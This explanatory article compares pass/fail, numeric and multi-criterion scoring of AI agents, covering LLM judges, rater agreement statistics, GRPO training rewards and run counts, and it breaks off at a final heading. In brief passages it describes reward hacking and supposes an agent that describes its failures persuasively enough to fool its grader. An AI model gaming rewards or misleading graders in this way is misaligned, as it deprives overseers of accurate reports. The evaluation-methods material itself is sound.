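# Binary, scalar and multi-dimensional scores for judging what AI agents achieve

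## What are binary, scalar and multi-dimensional scores?

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that uses tools to work on a task over many steps. It might search a database, run code or send a message, then use the result to choose its next step. Developers score agents' work to find out how good the agents are and to train them to do better.

A score can take one of three formats. A binary score is pass or fail, recorded as 1 or 0. A scalar score is one number on a scale with more than two levels, such as a mark out of 100. A multi-dimensional score has a separate score for each of several criteria. The formats differ in how consistently graders apply them, how much a reader learns from them, and how easily an agent can score well without doing the job well.

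### Runs, outcomes and graders

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines most of the terms that testers use in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. (Anthropic calls this a "trial"; other authors write "rollout" or "episode".) Agents rarely behave the same way twice, so testers usually give them several runs at each task. The transcript is the complete record of a run, including every message, tool call and tool result. The outcome is the state of the environment when the run ends, and it can contradict the transcript. An agent may finish by telling a customer that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the database holds a reservation.

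A grader is the program, person or language model that assigns the score. A language model used as a grader is called an LLM judge. Programs are fast, cheap and consistent, but they can reject good work that takes an unexpected form. Anthropic reports that one test marked 96.12 as wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991…. This and other faults led to a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 on the benchmark CORE-Bench. The model scored 95% after researchers fixed the faults and gave it a less restrictive setup.

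Human experts can judge things that no program can, but they are slow and expensive. An LLM judge can also read free text and accept an answer however it is worded. But it costs more than a program and may give different verdicts on the same run, so developers need to check it against human experts.

### One refund in three formats

Take a customer-service agent whose task is to refund a customer $40 for a broken kettle. A good run meets five criteria:

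- the agent verifies the customer's identity;
- it refunds the correct amount;
- it explains the result;
- it keeps a polite tone;
- it logs the case.

A written list of criteria like this is a rubric, and many rubrics also give each criterion a weight. A program can search the transcript for the identity check and look up the refund and the case log in the database, but the explanation and the tone need a person or an LLM judge. Anthropic divides the work similarly in its own refund task, where programs check the status of the ticket, the refund and the required tool calls, and an LLM judge decides whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly.

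Suppose the agent refunds $40, politely explains what it has done and logs the case, but never checks who the customer is. The table compares this run with one in which the agent does everything right except log the case.

| Format | Run without identity check | Run without case log |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-dimensional (identity, amount, explanation, tone, log) | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Scalar (share of criteria met) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
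| Binary (all five required) | 0 | 0 |
| Binary (correct refund in the database) | 1 | 1 |

Only the five separate marks distinguish the two runs, and the difference matters because in one of them the agent may have sent money to a stranger. The scalar score shows that each run was mostly right, but not where it went wrong. The binary score gives a clear verdict, but its meaning depends entirely on the rule behind it, and either rule gives both runs the same verdict.

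The scalar score records partial progress, which the strict binary score discards. Anthropic argues for partial credit because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer, but fails to issue the refund, is better than one that fails immediately, even though an all-or-nothing rule gives both 0.

Weighting the criteria only partly improves the scalar score. If identity and amount count 3 points each, explanation 2, and tone and log 1 each, the run without the identity check falls to 0.7 and the run without the log rises to 0.9. But an agent that verifies the customer, pays the right sum and logs the case, but is rude and explains nothing, also gets 0.7. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) note in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that different patterns of verdicts can produce the same weighted sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) adds that an agent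 can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones.

A multi-dimensional score doesn't show which of two runs is better unless one does at least as well as the other on every criterion. Yes/no marks also don't show degree, since a curt message and an insulting one both get 0 for tone. Marking tone from 1 to 5 instead would make that dimension scalar. Graders often mix the formats. A rubric of yes/no items is binary for each item, multi-dimensional as a list, and scalar once someone adds up the marks.

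Published tests of service agents show the same range. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) had agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline, and gave each run a binary score. A run scores 1 only if the final database matches the single correct state and the agent told the customer all the required facts. Otherwise it scores 0. Yao and colleagues note that a pass may not be enough for success, because an agent could pass even if it broke the shop's policy by processing a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation.

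*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grades outcome and process separately. Of 840 runs by agents built on seven models, 69.29% passed on outcome and only 13.81% passed on both. The process grade is strict because a single failed finding of any severity fails the run. Still, a reader needs both percentages to see that most of these agents' trouble lay in how they reached the result. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test built on customer records, separates four aspects of a run: the outcome, the sequence of actions, the time and cost, and compliance with policy.

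### What "sparse" and "rich" mean

Researchers often describe a score as sparse or, in contrast, rich or dense. These terms conflate three properties: how many levels the score has, how many criteria it covers separately, and at how many points in the run a grader assigns it.

| Score for the refund run | Levels | Separate criteria | Moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail at the end | 2 | 1 | 1 |
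| Mark from 0 to 100 at the end | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| Five yes/no marks at the end | 2 for each mark | 5 | 1 |
| Sum of the five marks at the end | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Pass or fail after every tool call | 2 | 1 | 1 per call |

A pass/fail test at the end is sparse in all three respects. A mark out of 100 at the end has many levels, but it is still sparse in the other two respects because it is one overall judgement made at one moment.

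Authors use "sparse" and "dense" for different properties of a reward and rarely say which they mean. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026), a model has to put shuffled paragraphs back in order. The sparse reward is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for anything else, and the dense reward gives partial credit. Both are given once, at the end, so they differ in the number of levels. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the dense reward gives credit for several properties of the result, which is closer to a difference in the number of criteria.

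*Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "sparse" and "dense" to describe when the agent gets a reward. The sparse reward comes once for the whole run, whereas the dense reward puts a separate value on each tool call. The sparse reward can still take many values, because it multiplies the accuracy of the agent's final answer by the share of its tool calls that left the model less uncertain about what to write next. For example, an answer with an accuracy of 0.8, after four calls of which three reduced the uncertainty, earns 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

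Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) use "dense" in two senses in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. In a task that requires the model to produce a fixed film quotation, the dense reward is a single graded score at the end, based on the number of edits between the output and the target. In mathematics problems, it is credit for intermediate reasoning steps. Evidence that "dense rewards help" may therefore be about finer-grained scores, more criteria or more frequent scoring, and a result about one may not apply to the others.

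### Measuring an agent and training it

Measuring an agent doesn't change it. People reading the results can look at five marks side by side or compare two agents on identity checks alone, and they can put off deciding how much politeness is worth.

In reinforcement learning, an agent makes several runs at the same task, and a grader gives each run a score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, its current way of choosing actions, so that runs with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest less likely. The cycle repeats with the changed policy, often thousands of times. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the model as becoming "more like the answers marked as correct and less like the others". The algorithm responds only to the reward, so an agent may learn to raise it without achieving what the developers wanted,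 a failure known as reward hacking.

A widely used algorithm of this kind is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used it to train the reasoning model of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), with 16 runs at each question. The older standard method needed a second model, about as large as the agent, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the average of the group instead. For a group of n runs with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of run i is

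Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean. A positive advantage makes the run more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The size of the advantage sets how hard the algorithm pushes, within limits that stop the policy from changing too much at once.

Four runs at the refund task show how the score's format affects this calculation. A run earns the binary reward below only if it meets all five criteria, while the scalar reward is the share of criteria it meets.

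| Run | Binary reward | Advantage | Scalar reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 1 | +1.73 | 1.0 | +1.15 |
| No case log | 0 | −0.58 | 0.8 | +0.23 |
| No identity check | 0 | −0.58 | 0.8 | +0.23 |
| Correct refund and case log only | 0 | −0.58 | 0.4 | −1.61 |

The binary rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433, so the complete run gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73. The other three runs all get the same negative value, although one is far worse than the other two. With the scalar reward (mean 0.75, standard deviation 0.218), the algorithm separates the bad run from the nearly good ones. But it also makes the run without the identity check more likely, because its reward of 0.8 is above the mean.

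The formula matters for the choice of format because a group contributes nothing to training if all its runs get the same reward, since every difference from the mean is then zero. This happens both when the agent passes every run and when it fails every run.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, so a stray difference of 0.01 in an LLM judge's scores can affect training as much as the difference between success and failure. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, list this among the known distortions of GRPO. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, but its updates are noisier.

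GRPO's formula takes one number per run, so a multi-dimensional score must first become a scalar. DeepSeek did this in *DeepSeek-R1* by summing two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for the required layout. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common procedure for rubrics, in which an LLM judge marks each criterion 1 or 0 and a weighted average of the marks gives a reward between 0 and 1.

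Scoring more moments in a run requires a different change to GRPO. In its basic form, GRPO gives every word of a run the same advantage, so a well-executed identity check gets no more credit than a clumsy apology in the same conversation. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with a reward at the end of each reasoning step. Each word's advantage is then the sum of the normalised rewards from its own step onwards, so a mistake counts against the step it occurs in and all earlier steps, but not later ones.

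## Which format do graders apply most consistently?

Graders give exactly the same score more often on a yes/no question than on a mark out of 10, partly because having fewer options makes chance matches more likely. Many people who build evaluations recommend pass/fail scores, and the higher agreement they expect is one reason. But scales are often as consistent when the statistics account for chance and the size of each disagreement. Whether a grader can check a criterion against facts seems to affect consistency more than the number of levels does.

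Graders can be consistent in three ways. One grader may give the same run the same score twice (repeatability), different graders may give it the same score, or an automated grader may give it the score that a person would. A deterministic program always gives the same run the same score in any format, though that score can be wrong every time, as with the test that rejected 96.12. The choice of format therefore affects consistency mainly for people and LLM judges.

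### How to measure agreement

Suppose two raters, A and B, mark the same 100 runs as fail, partial or pass.

| | B: fail | B: partial | B: pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fail | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| A: partial | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| A: pass | 0 | 5 | 35 |

**Raw agreement** is the share of runs that get the same score from both raters. Here it is 25 + 10 + 35 = 70 out of 100. Some of that agreement is due to chance. Each rater gives 35 fails, 25 partials and 40 passes, so they would agree on about 0.35² + 0.25² + 0.40² = 34.5% of runs even if both assigned these scores at random.

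**Cohen's kappa** corrects for this. It is 0 when raters agree no more than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.345) / (1 − 0.345) = 0.54

Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high, because raters who pass nearly everything agree most of the time by chance. *SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models clarify incomplete or contradictory scientific requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro and a human rater gave yes/no judgments on whether the model being tested stayed consistent with what the user had already told it. They agreed on 83.8% of 80 cases, but kappa was only 0.20. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement.

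**Weighted kappa** penalizes small disagreements between raters less than large ones. In the usual quadratic version, the penalty grows with the square of the distance between the scores, so "fail" against "pass" carries four times the penalty of "fail" against "partial". Raters A and B never disagree over "fail" versus "pass", and their weighted kappa is 0.80.

The **intraclass correlation** (ICC) suits numerical marks. It measures how much of the variation in marks comes from differences between the runs rather than from the raters. The version for absolute agreement is also lower when one rater is consistently more generous. If rater A gives four runs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and rater B gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the ordinary correlation is 1 but this ICC is 0.77.

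**Macro F1** measures how well a judge matches a reference rater, normally a human, whose scores are treated as correct. For each level, precision is the share of the judge's uses of that level where the human also gave that level, and recall is the share of the human's uses that the judge matches. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1 is the average of F1 over the levels, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. With A as the reference, B's F1 is 0.71 for fail, 0.88 for pass and only 0.40 for partial, which gives a macro F1 of 0.66.

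### What happens when graders drop the middle level

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the result that seems to favour pass/fail most clearly. It tested three "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports, on 101 requests for which experts had written 2,593 criteria. Nine expert annotators marked the 303 reports, and three LLM judges (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied.

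The judges matched the experts with a macro F1 of 0.53 to 0.57 on these three levels, depending on the judge and the agent, and 0.72 to 0.76 on two levels. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit introduces ambiguity without helping to tell good work from bad.

The comparison doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because Sharma and colleagues produced the binary scores by counting every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", rather than by asking graders a yes/no question. Merging two levels can never lower raw agreement and will usually raise it. In the example above, raters A and B disagree on 30 runs, and 20 of those disagreements are "fail" against "partial". Merging these two levels raises the number of runs they agree on from 70 to 90, even though neither rater has changed a judgement.

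| Statistic for raters A and B | Three levels | Partial counts as fail | Partial counts as pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Macro F1 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

Macro F1 rises more in this invented example than it did in the experiment. Part of the rise is again due to chance, because a judge that guesses, but uses each level as often as the human does, gets a macro F1 of about 1/3 on three levels and 1/2 on two. Measured from those baselines, the best judge in the experiment got 52% of the way to a perfect score on two levels and 35% on three. Pass/fail still leads after this correction, but it also leads for A and B, at 79% against 49%, even though their binary scores contain no new judgements. A fair test would ask one group of graders for three levels and another group for pass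 or fail from the start.

The higher agreement is still useful to a developer who needs only a verdict. Graders who can't agree on whether a report fails or half-succeeds may well agree that it doesn't fully succeed. But this depends on where the pass mark is set. If partial success counts as a pass, kappa hardly changes, as the last column of the table shows. A developer who collects three levels can see where graders disagree and then move the pass mark, but pass/fail verdicts can't be split into three levels afterwards.

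Sharma and colleagues also found that the wording of a criterion can matter as much as the format. Adding short examples to the criteria raised macro F1 by 0.01 to 0.04. When a language model rewrote the criteria at greater length, macro F1 on the binary scores fell by about 0.2, about as much as the judges lost by going from two levels to three.

### The evidence for scales

A pass mark can also turn a small disagreement into a complete one. If the pass mark is 6 out of 10, a rater who gives a run 5 fails it, while a rater who gives it 6 passes it.

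Converting scalar marks to pass/fail verdicts can lower the measured agreement between raters, even if they grade just as carefully. Suppose two raters' marks follow bell curves and correlate at r, and the pass mark is in the middle, so that half the runs pass. The raters then give the same verdict on a fraction 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of the runs. For r = 0.8 that is 80%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.59. The verdicts don't show that most of the raters' disagreements were small.

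In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on three scales of different lengths. The items came in equal numbers from six existing test sets, covering tasks such as judging the similarity of two sentences, spotting toxic text, and rating summaries and chat answers. The table compares the students' average score for each item with the models' average.

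| Scale | ICC between people and models | Average difference, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.111 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.122 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.115 |

Graders were least consistent on the 0–10 scale, not the 0–100 scale, so disagreement doesn't simply increase with the number of points available. This is a concern for the many developers who ask a judge for a mark out of 10.

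However, Li and colleagues let raters use fractions on every scale, so someone scoring from 0 to 5 could still give 3.7. The experiment therefore tested the range of the numbers and isn't evidence for using few levels. It also had no pass/fail condition. The lead of 0–5 over 0–100 is small, too. The 0–5 scale did best on four of the six test sets, but 0–100 was better for sentence similarity and 0–10 for the chat answers of MT-Bench.

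The choice of model and the type of item both affected agreement more than the choice of scale did. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-4o alone reached an ICC of 0.816 with the human average and the much smaller Mistral 7B reached 0.596, a gap over four times as large as the one between the best and worst scales. The type of item mattered even more, with agreement on that scale at 0.905 for sentence similarity and 0.517 for chat answers. The models' marks were slightly closer to the students' marks for chat answers, differing by 8.5% of the scale on average, compared with 10.2% for sentence similarity. The ICC for chat answers was lower because a judge can stay close to the human marks without identifying which answers people thought better or worse.

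*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used both binary and scalar scores in one benchmark, where agents propose formulas to explain scientific data. For some tasks, an LLM judge answered a list of yes/no questions, such as whether a formula's predictions stay within physical limits. For others, it gave one of five scores for how much of a hidden law the agent had recovered, from nothing relevant to the complete structure. Five experts then marked a sample of the same work without seeing the judge's scores.

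| Format | Exact agreement, judge and experts | Kappa, judge and experts | Average kappa between two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no (892 checks) | 92% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Five levels (135 formulas) | 66.7% | 0.84, weighted | 0.84, weighted |

The yes/no checks had much higher exact agreement than the five-level score (92% against 66.7%), but those figures alone make the five-level score look far worse than it is. The judge and the experts were within one level of each other on 98.5% of the formulas. Weighted kappa gives credit for near misses, and by that measure the judge agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. The two formats' kappas aren't strictly comparable, since the formats answered different questions and only the five-level score allows near misses. The sample was also spread evenly over high and low scores, and kappa tends to be lower where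 most of the work gets the same mark.

The scientific-request test also uses both formats, and its results depend on how the score is built. Somasekharan and colleagues planted gaps or contradictions in each request and compared three LLM judges with one human rater.

| What the judge decides | Format | Agreement with the human rater |
|---|---|---|
| Is the final specification right? | yes/no | kappa 0.64–0.70 |
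| Did the model get there by raising every planted problem with the user? | yes/no | kappa 0.47–0.55 |
| Did it stay consistent with the conversation? | yes/no | kappa 0.10–0.22 |
| Did it point out the contradiction? | yes/no | kappa 0.14–0.19 |
| How well did it capture the user's intent? | ordered levels | weighted kappa 0.05–0.09 |
| What share of the planted problems did it raise? | 0 to 1 | rank correlation 0.90–0.97 |
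| What share of its questions were about planted problems? | 0 to 1 | rank correlation 0.90–0.95 |

Scores with more than two levels produced both the best and the worst results. The worst was a broad impression of how well the model understood what the user wanted. The two best were fractions, which a judge can work out by deciding about one problem or one question at a time. Misjudging one of several problems changes such a fraction only slightly, but it can reverse a yes-or-no verdict on whether the model raised them all. Rank correlation is more forgiving than kappa because it doesn't penalize a judge for always being too generous. But this doesn't fully explain the result, since the judges' fractions were also within 0.02 to 0.06 of the human's on average. With 80 cases and one human rater, the exact figures are uncertain.

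Psychologists studied the same question in questionnaires long before LLM judges existed. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal Number of Response Categories in Rating Scales*, had 149 people rate a shop or restaurant on scales with 2 to 11 options, and on one with 101. The scales with two, three or four options did relatively poorly on several measures of reliability and validity, and results improved up to about seven options. When people repeated their ratings later, their answers tended to be less stable on scales with more than ten options. Li and colleagues also cite studies in which people rating computer-generated text agreed more on fine scales than on coarse or binary ones.

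This research is good evidence that fewer options are not always more reliable. But it concerns opinions and impressions, where seven levels of satisfaction make sense, so it is less relevant to judging whether an agent refunded $40.

### Judges that agree with each other but not with people

Repeatability is the easiest kind of consistency to test, because a developer only has to grade the same runs again. Li and colleagues ran a related check, comparing each model's scores for the same items across the three scales after converting them all to a range from 0 to 1. For toxicity and sentence similarity the models were very stable, with average ICCs of about 0.95. For chat answers the average was 0.74, and Mistral 7B's ICC was only 0.48, so changing the scale can change the judgement as well as the units.

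A judge can give repeatable scores and still be wrong. Li and colleagues reran two of the models with less randomness in their output, and on the 0–5 scale this raised agreement with people by only 0.02 to 0.03. Averaging repeated scores from the same judge wouldn't remove most of the disagreement, because most of it was not random noise.

Developers often use several different judges instead and take their agreement as a sign of quality. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) show why this is risky in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*. They had five language models mark 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people had also marked each answer. The table gives the average correlation between two raters of each kind.

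| Criterion | Levels | Two people | Two models | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 3 | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 3 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 2 | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |

On the last two criteria, the models agreed with each other about as much as people did with each other, but they agreed much less with people. The models seem to apply a similar standard of quality to one another, but a different one from people. A developer who looked only at agreement between models could not detect this difference.

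Averaging marks from more model judges brought the result closer to the human marks on all three criteria, but each extra judge helped less than the one before. On task quality, the average of two models was already closer to the human marks than a typical person's marks were. On the other two criteria, Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that no number of these models would get that close, because averaging removes the models' individual errors but not the bias they share.

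The yes/no criterion has no advantage in this table. Agreement between a model and a person was 66% of the agreement between two people on hallucinations, the yes/no criterion, compared with 58% on linguistic acceptability and 88% on task quality, which both have three levels. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the higher figure for task quality to its being the only criterion with a verifiable answer. One criterion is weak evidence for a general rule, but the grading-scale experiment and the scientific-request test showed much the same pattern.

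A grader answering a yes/no question must also decide how good is good enough. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write research plans and graded each plan against ten specific criteria. For each criterion, an LLM grader had to check the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, which covered problems such as vagueness, overlooked flaws and needless cost. The plan failed the criterion if it violated any guideline. In early experiments, this worked better than asking directly for a yes/no answer or a number.

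Human experts marked the same kind of criteria more leniently. They generally accepted a criterion if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly, and passed 73.8% of the criteria for plans from the untrained model. Under the strict rule, Claude 4 Sonnet passed 24.1% of the criteria for reference solutions that another model had summarised from published papers. The plans were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the wide gap suggests that the experts and Claude interpreted "satisfied" differently.

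Even when three leading models followed the instructions written for the human experts, their majority vote agreed with the experts' consensus at a kappa of only 0.297. Goel and colleagues argue that such grading is noisy for a single plan but useful when averaged over many. That is reasonable if the errors are random, but averaging over more plans won't correct for a judge that is consistently stricter than people.

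### Correcting for a binary grader's errors

Pass/fail has a clearer advantage in correcting errors of this kind. A binary grader can go wrong in only two ways, by failing a run that succeeded or passing a run that failed. A developer who knows how often each happens can work out the true pass rate from the reported one.

Suppose a grader passes 90% of true successes and fails 80% of true failures, so it wrongly passes the other 20%. If p is the true success rate, then

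observed pass rate = 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

If the observed pass rate is 62%, the agent's true success rate is therefore p = (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.60. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The error rates come from an audit in which people carefully grade a random sample of the runs. For instance, they might look at 200 runs and find 120 successes, of which the grader passed 108, and 80 failures, of which it failed 64. The sample has to include both runs the grader passed and runs it failed, or the audit will miss one of the two kinds of error.

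Uncorrected grading errors also make agents look more alike than they are. With these error rates, an agent that truly succeeds 90% of the time has an observed pass rate of 83%. Its real lead over the 60% agent is 30 points, but its observed lead is only 21.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by 0.7 also magnifies the random error. On 500 runs, a margin of about ±4 points becomes about ±6. Uncertainty about the grader's error rates widens the margin further. If the grader catches 75% of failures instead of 80%, the same 62% implies a true rate of 57%, and if it catches 85%, the true rate is 63%. If a grader passes successes and failures equally often, its results give no information about the true rate and can't be corrected.

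Correcting fully for a grader's errors requires many more numbers with a scale than with a binary score. The developer has to know how often a run that deserves a 7 gets a 6, an 8 or anything else, and the same for every other mark. Three levels require 6 such error rates, five require 20, and a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10 requires 110. A developer who needs only the average score can instead have people mark a random sample and subtract the grader's average error. But those people must agree on what a 7 is, whereas they can often settle whether a refund went through by looking at the database.

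Both corrections assume that the grader makes the same errors on new runs as it did on the audited ones. Suppose a new version of the agent also succeeds 60% of the time but describes its failures more persuasively, so that the grader now catches only 60% of those failures. The observed pass rate rises to 70%, and the old correction turns this into 71%. The agent seems to have improved by 11 points when it hasn't improved, and only a fresh audit would reveal the mistake.

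## How much does each format tell you?

A score can be consistent but carry little information. A score with more levels can give more detail about each run, so that testers need fewer runs to tell two agents apart, but the gain is usually much smaller than the number of levels suggests. When LLM judges mark out of 100, their scores carry about as much information as a scale with 7 to 12 equally used levels. Running each task several times can also recover some of the detail that pass/fail scores lose.

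### Measuring information in bits

In information theory, a result carries more information the less likely it was. A result with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. If an agent passes a task half the time, a pass carries 1 bit. If it passes 95% of the time, a pass carries 0.07 bits and a failure carries 4.3.

The **entropy** of a score is the average information in one result. For a binary score with pass rate p it is

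H = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

The entropy of a pass/fail result is highest at a 50% pass rate, where it is 1 bit. At a pass rate of 5% or 95%, it is 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.074 = 0.29 bits. A pass/fail test is therefore most informative when the agent passes about half the time.

A score with K levels, each used equally often, has an entropy of log₂K bits, which is 2.3 bits for five levels and 6.7 for the 101 levels of a 0–100 scale. A multi-dimensional score can carry as much information as its criteria do together. The table shows the entropy of five yes/no marks, such as those for the refund task, assuming the agent meets each criterion independently.

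| What the tester records | Agent meets each criterion 50% of the time | Agent meets each criterion 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate marks | 5.0 bits | 2.3 bits |
| Sum of the marks | 2.2 bits | 1.3 bits |
| Pass only if all five are met | 0.2 bits | 1.0 bit |

The strict binary score is least informative in the middle column because only 3% of runs pass. In the last column 59% pass, so it keeps much more of the information in the sum. If the agent always met or missed all five criteria together, the separate marks would give no more information than one of them.

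Entropy is only an upper limit on how much you can learn about the agent from a score, because it also counts noise. A judge that gave uniformly random marks out of 100 would produce 6.7 bits of entropy per run but no information about the agent. Grading errors reduce the information in a binary score too. If an agent succeeds half the time, a perfect grader provides 1 bit per run, but one that passes 90% of successes and rejects 80% of failures provides 0.40 bits.

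### When nearly every agent passes

A benchmark barely distinguishes between agents if nearly all of them pass it or nearly all fail it. Anthropic warns that large improvements in ability show up as small increases in score once only the hardest tasks remain unsolved.

Binary scores need many more runs to detect an improvement when an agent already succeeds on almost every run. Suppose an improvement multiplies an agent's odds of success by 1.24. That raises a 60% success rate to 65%, but a 95% rate only to 95.9%. By the calculation in the next part, reliably detecting the first gain takes about 1,470 runs of each version, and detecting the second takes about 8,000.

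A test with a pass rate near 100% can still show that an agent has got worse. If an agent normally passes 99% of the time, a failure after an update provides 6.6 bits of information. Anthropic recommends keeping such tests to catch lost abilities and using harder ones to measure progress. It also advises checking whether a task is faulty when a leading model fails it on every run, over many runs.

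Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied how common this problem is among 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the top models and their scores are close to the highest that anyone has achieved. If the top models can't be separated but the scores may still have room to rise, they call it stagnant. Their index compares the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅ with the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance:

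R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error, and saturation = exp(−R²)

The index is near 1 when chance could easily explain the gap. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in AI testing, notes that 14 of those had very high saturation. The combined rate of high and very high saturation was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% among those less than two years old.

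The count of 29 depends heavily on Akhtar and colleagues' choice to treat a test with n items as if it had only √n, which keeps a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. If the best model scores 95% on a 10,000-item test and the fifth-best scores 94%, the test has an index of 0.91, or "very high", when it is counted as 100 items. The index falls close to 0 when all the items are counted, because 10,000 items are enough to establish a one-point gap. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. Their ranking is therefore better supported than the claim that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated.

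The index applies to any score averaged over items, including fractional ones. Partial credit doesn't prevent saturation if every leading agent earns 0.97.

### How many runs it takes to tell two agents apart

Testers usually want to know which of two agents is better. The number of runs each agent needs depends on the size of the gap and on how much scores vary from run to run:

n = 7.85 × (variance of A's scores + variance of B's scores) / gap²

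The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². It gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap. Miller (2024) derives a more general version of the formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

The variance of a binary score is p(1 − p). For agents that succeed 60% and 65% of the time, that gives

n = 7.85 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470 runs each

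Now suppose partial-credit scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 for each agent and the agents' averages also differ by 0.05:

n = 7.85 × (0.25² + 0.25²) / 0.05² ≈ 390 runs each

The scalar score needs about a quarter as many runs because it varies less. No score between 0 and 1 can vary more than a binary score with the same average. Miller points out that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models also used the formula for binary scores on fractional scores, which tends to make the margins of error too wide.

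This comparison assumes that the gap stays at 0.05 when the scale changes, but it may shrink. If failed runs already score 0.7 for partial success, a success adds only 0.3, so the gap between the two agents falls from 0.05 to 0.015. If every failed run scored exactly 0.7, the standard deviation would shrink by the same proportion, and the test would again need 1,470 runs. Partial credit helps only if the marks for incomplete runs, or differences among the successful ones, are evidence of which agent is better. With a standard deviation of 0.25, partial credit loses its advantage over pass/fail once the gap shrinks to about 0.026.

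The calculation also assumes independent runs. Running 147 tasks ten times each doesn't give the same precision, because the choice of tasks also affects the result. If the tasks' pass rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, as in one of Miller's examples, those 1,470 runs would be only about as precise as 370 runs on different tasks. On one real reading test, where groups of questions shared a passage, Miller found that accounting for the groups tripled the margin of error.

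Testers can save runs without changing the score by giving both agents the same tasks and comparing them task by task. If the two agents' results have a correlation of 0.5, the binary test needs about 730 tasks instead of 1,470. Many published comparisons are still too small for the gaps they report. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such calculations, warns that a two-point gap on a few thousand items is often within the range of random variation.

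Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks, because early changes to an agent often have large effects. With 50 runs of each version, a pass/fail test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the pass rates are at least about 24 points apart, such as 60% and 84%. Fifty runs may be enough to show that a redesign worked, but not to choose between two similar models.

### What a pass mark throws away

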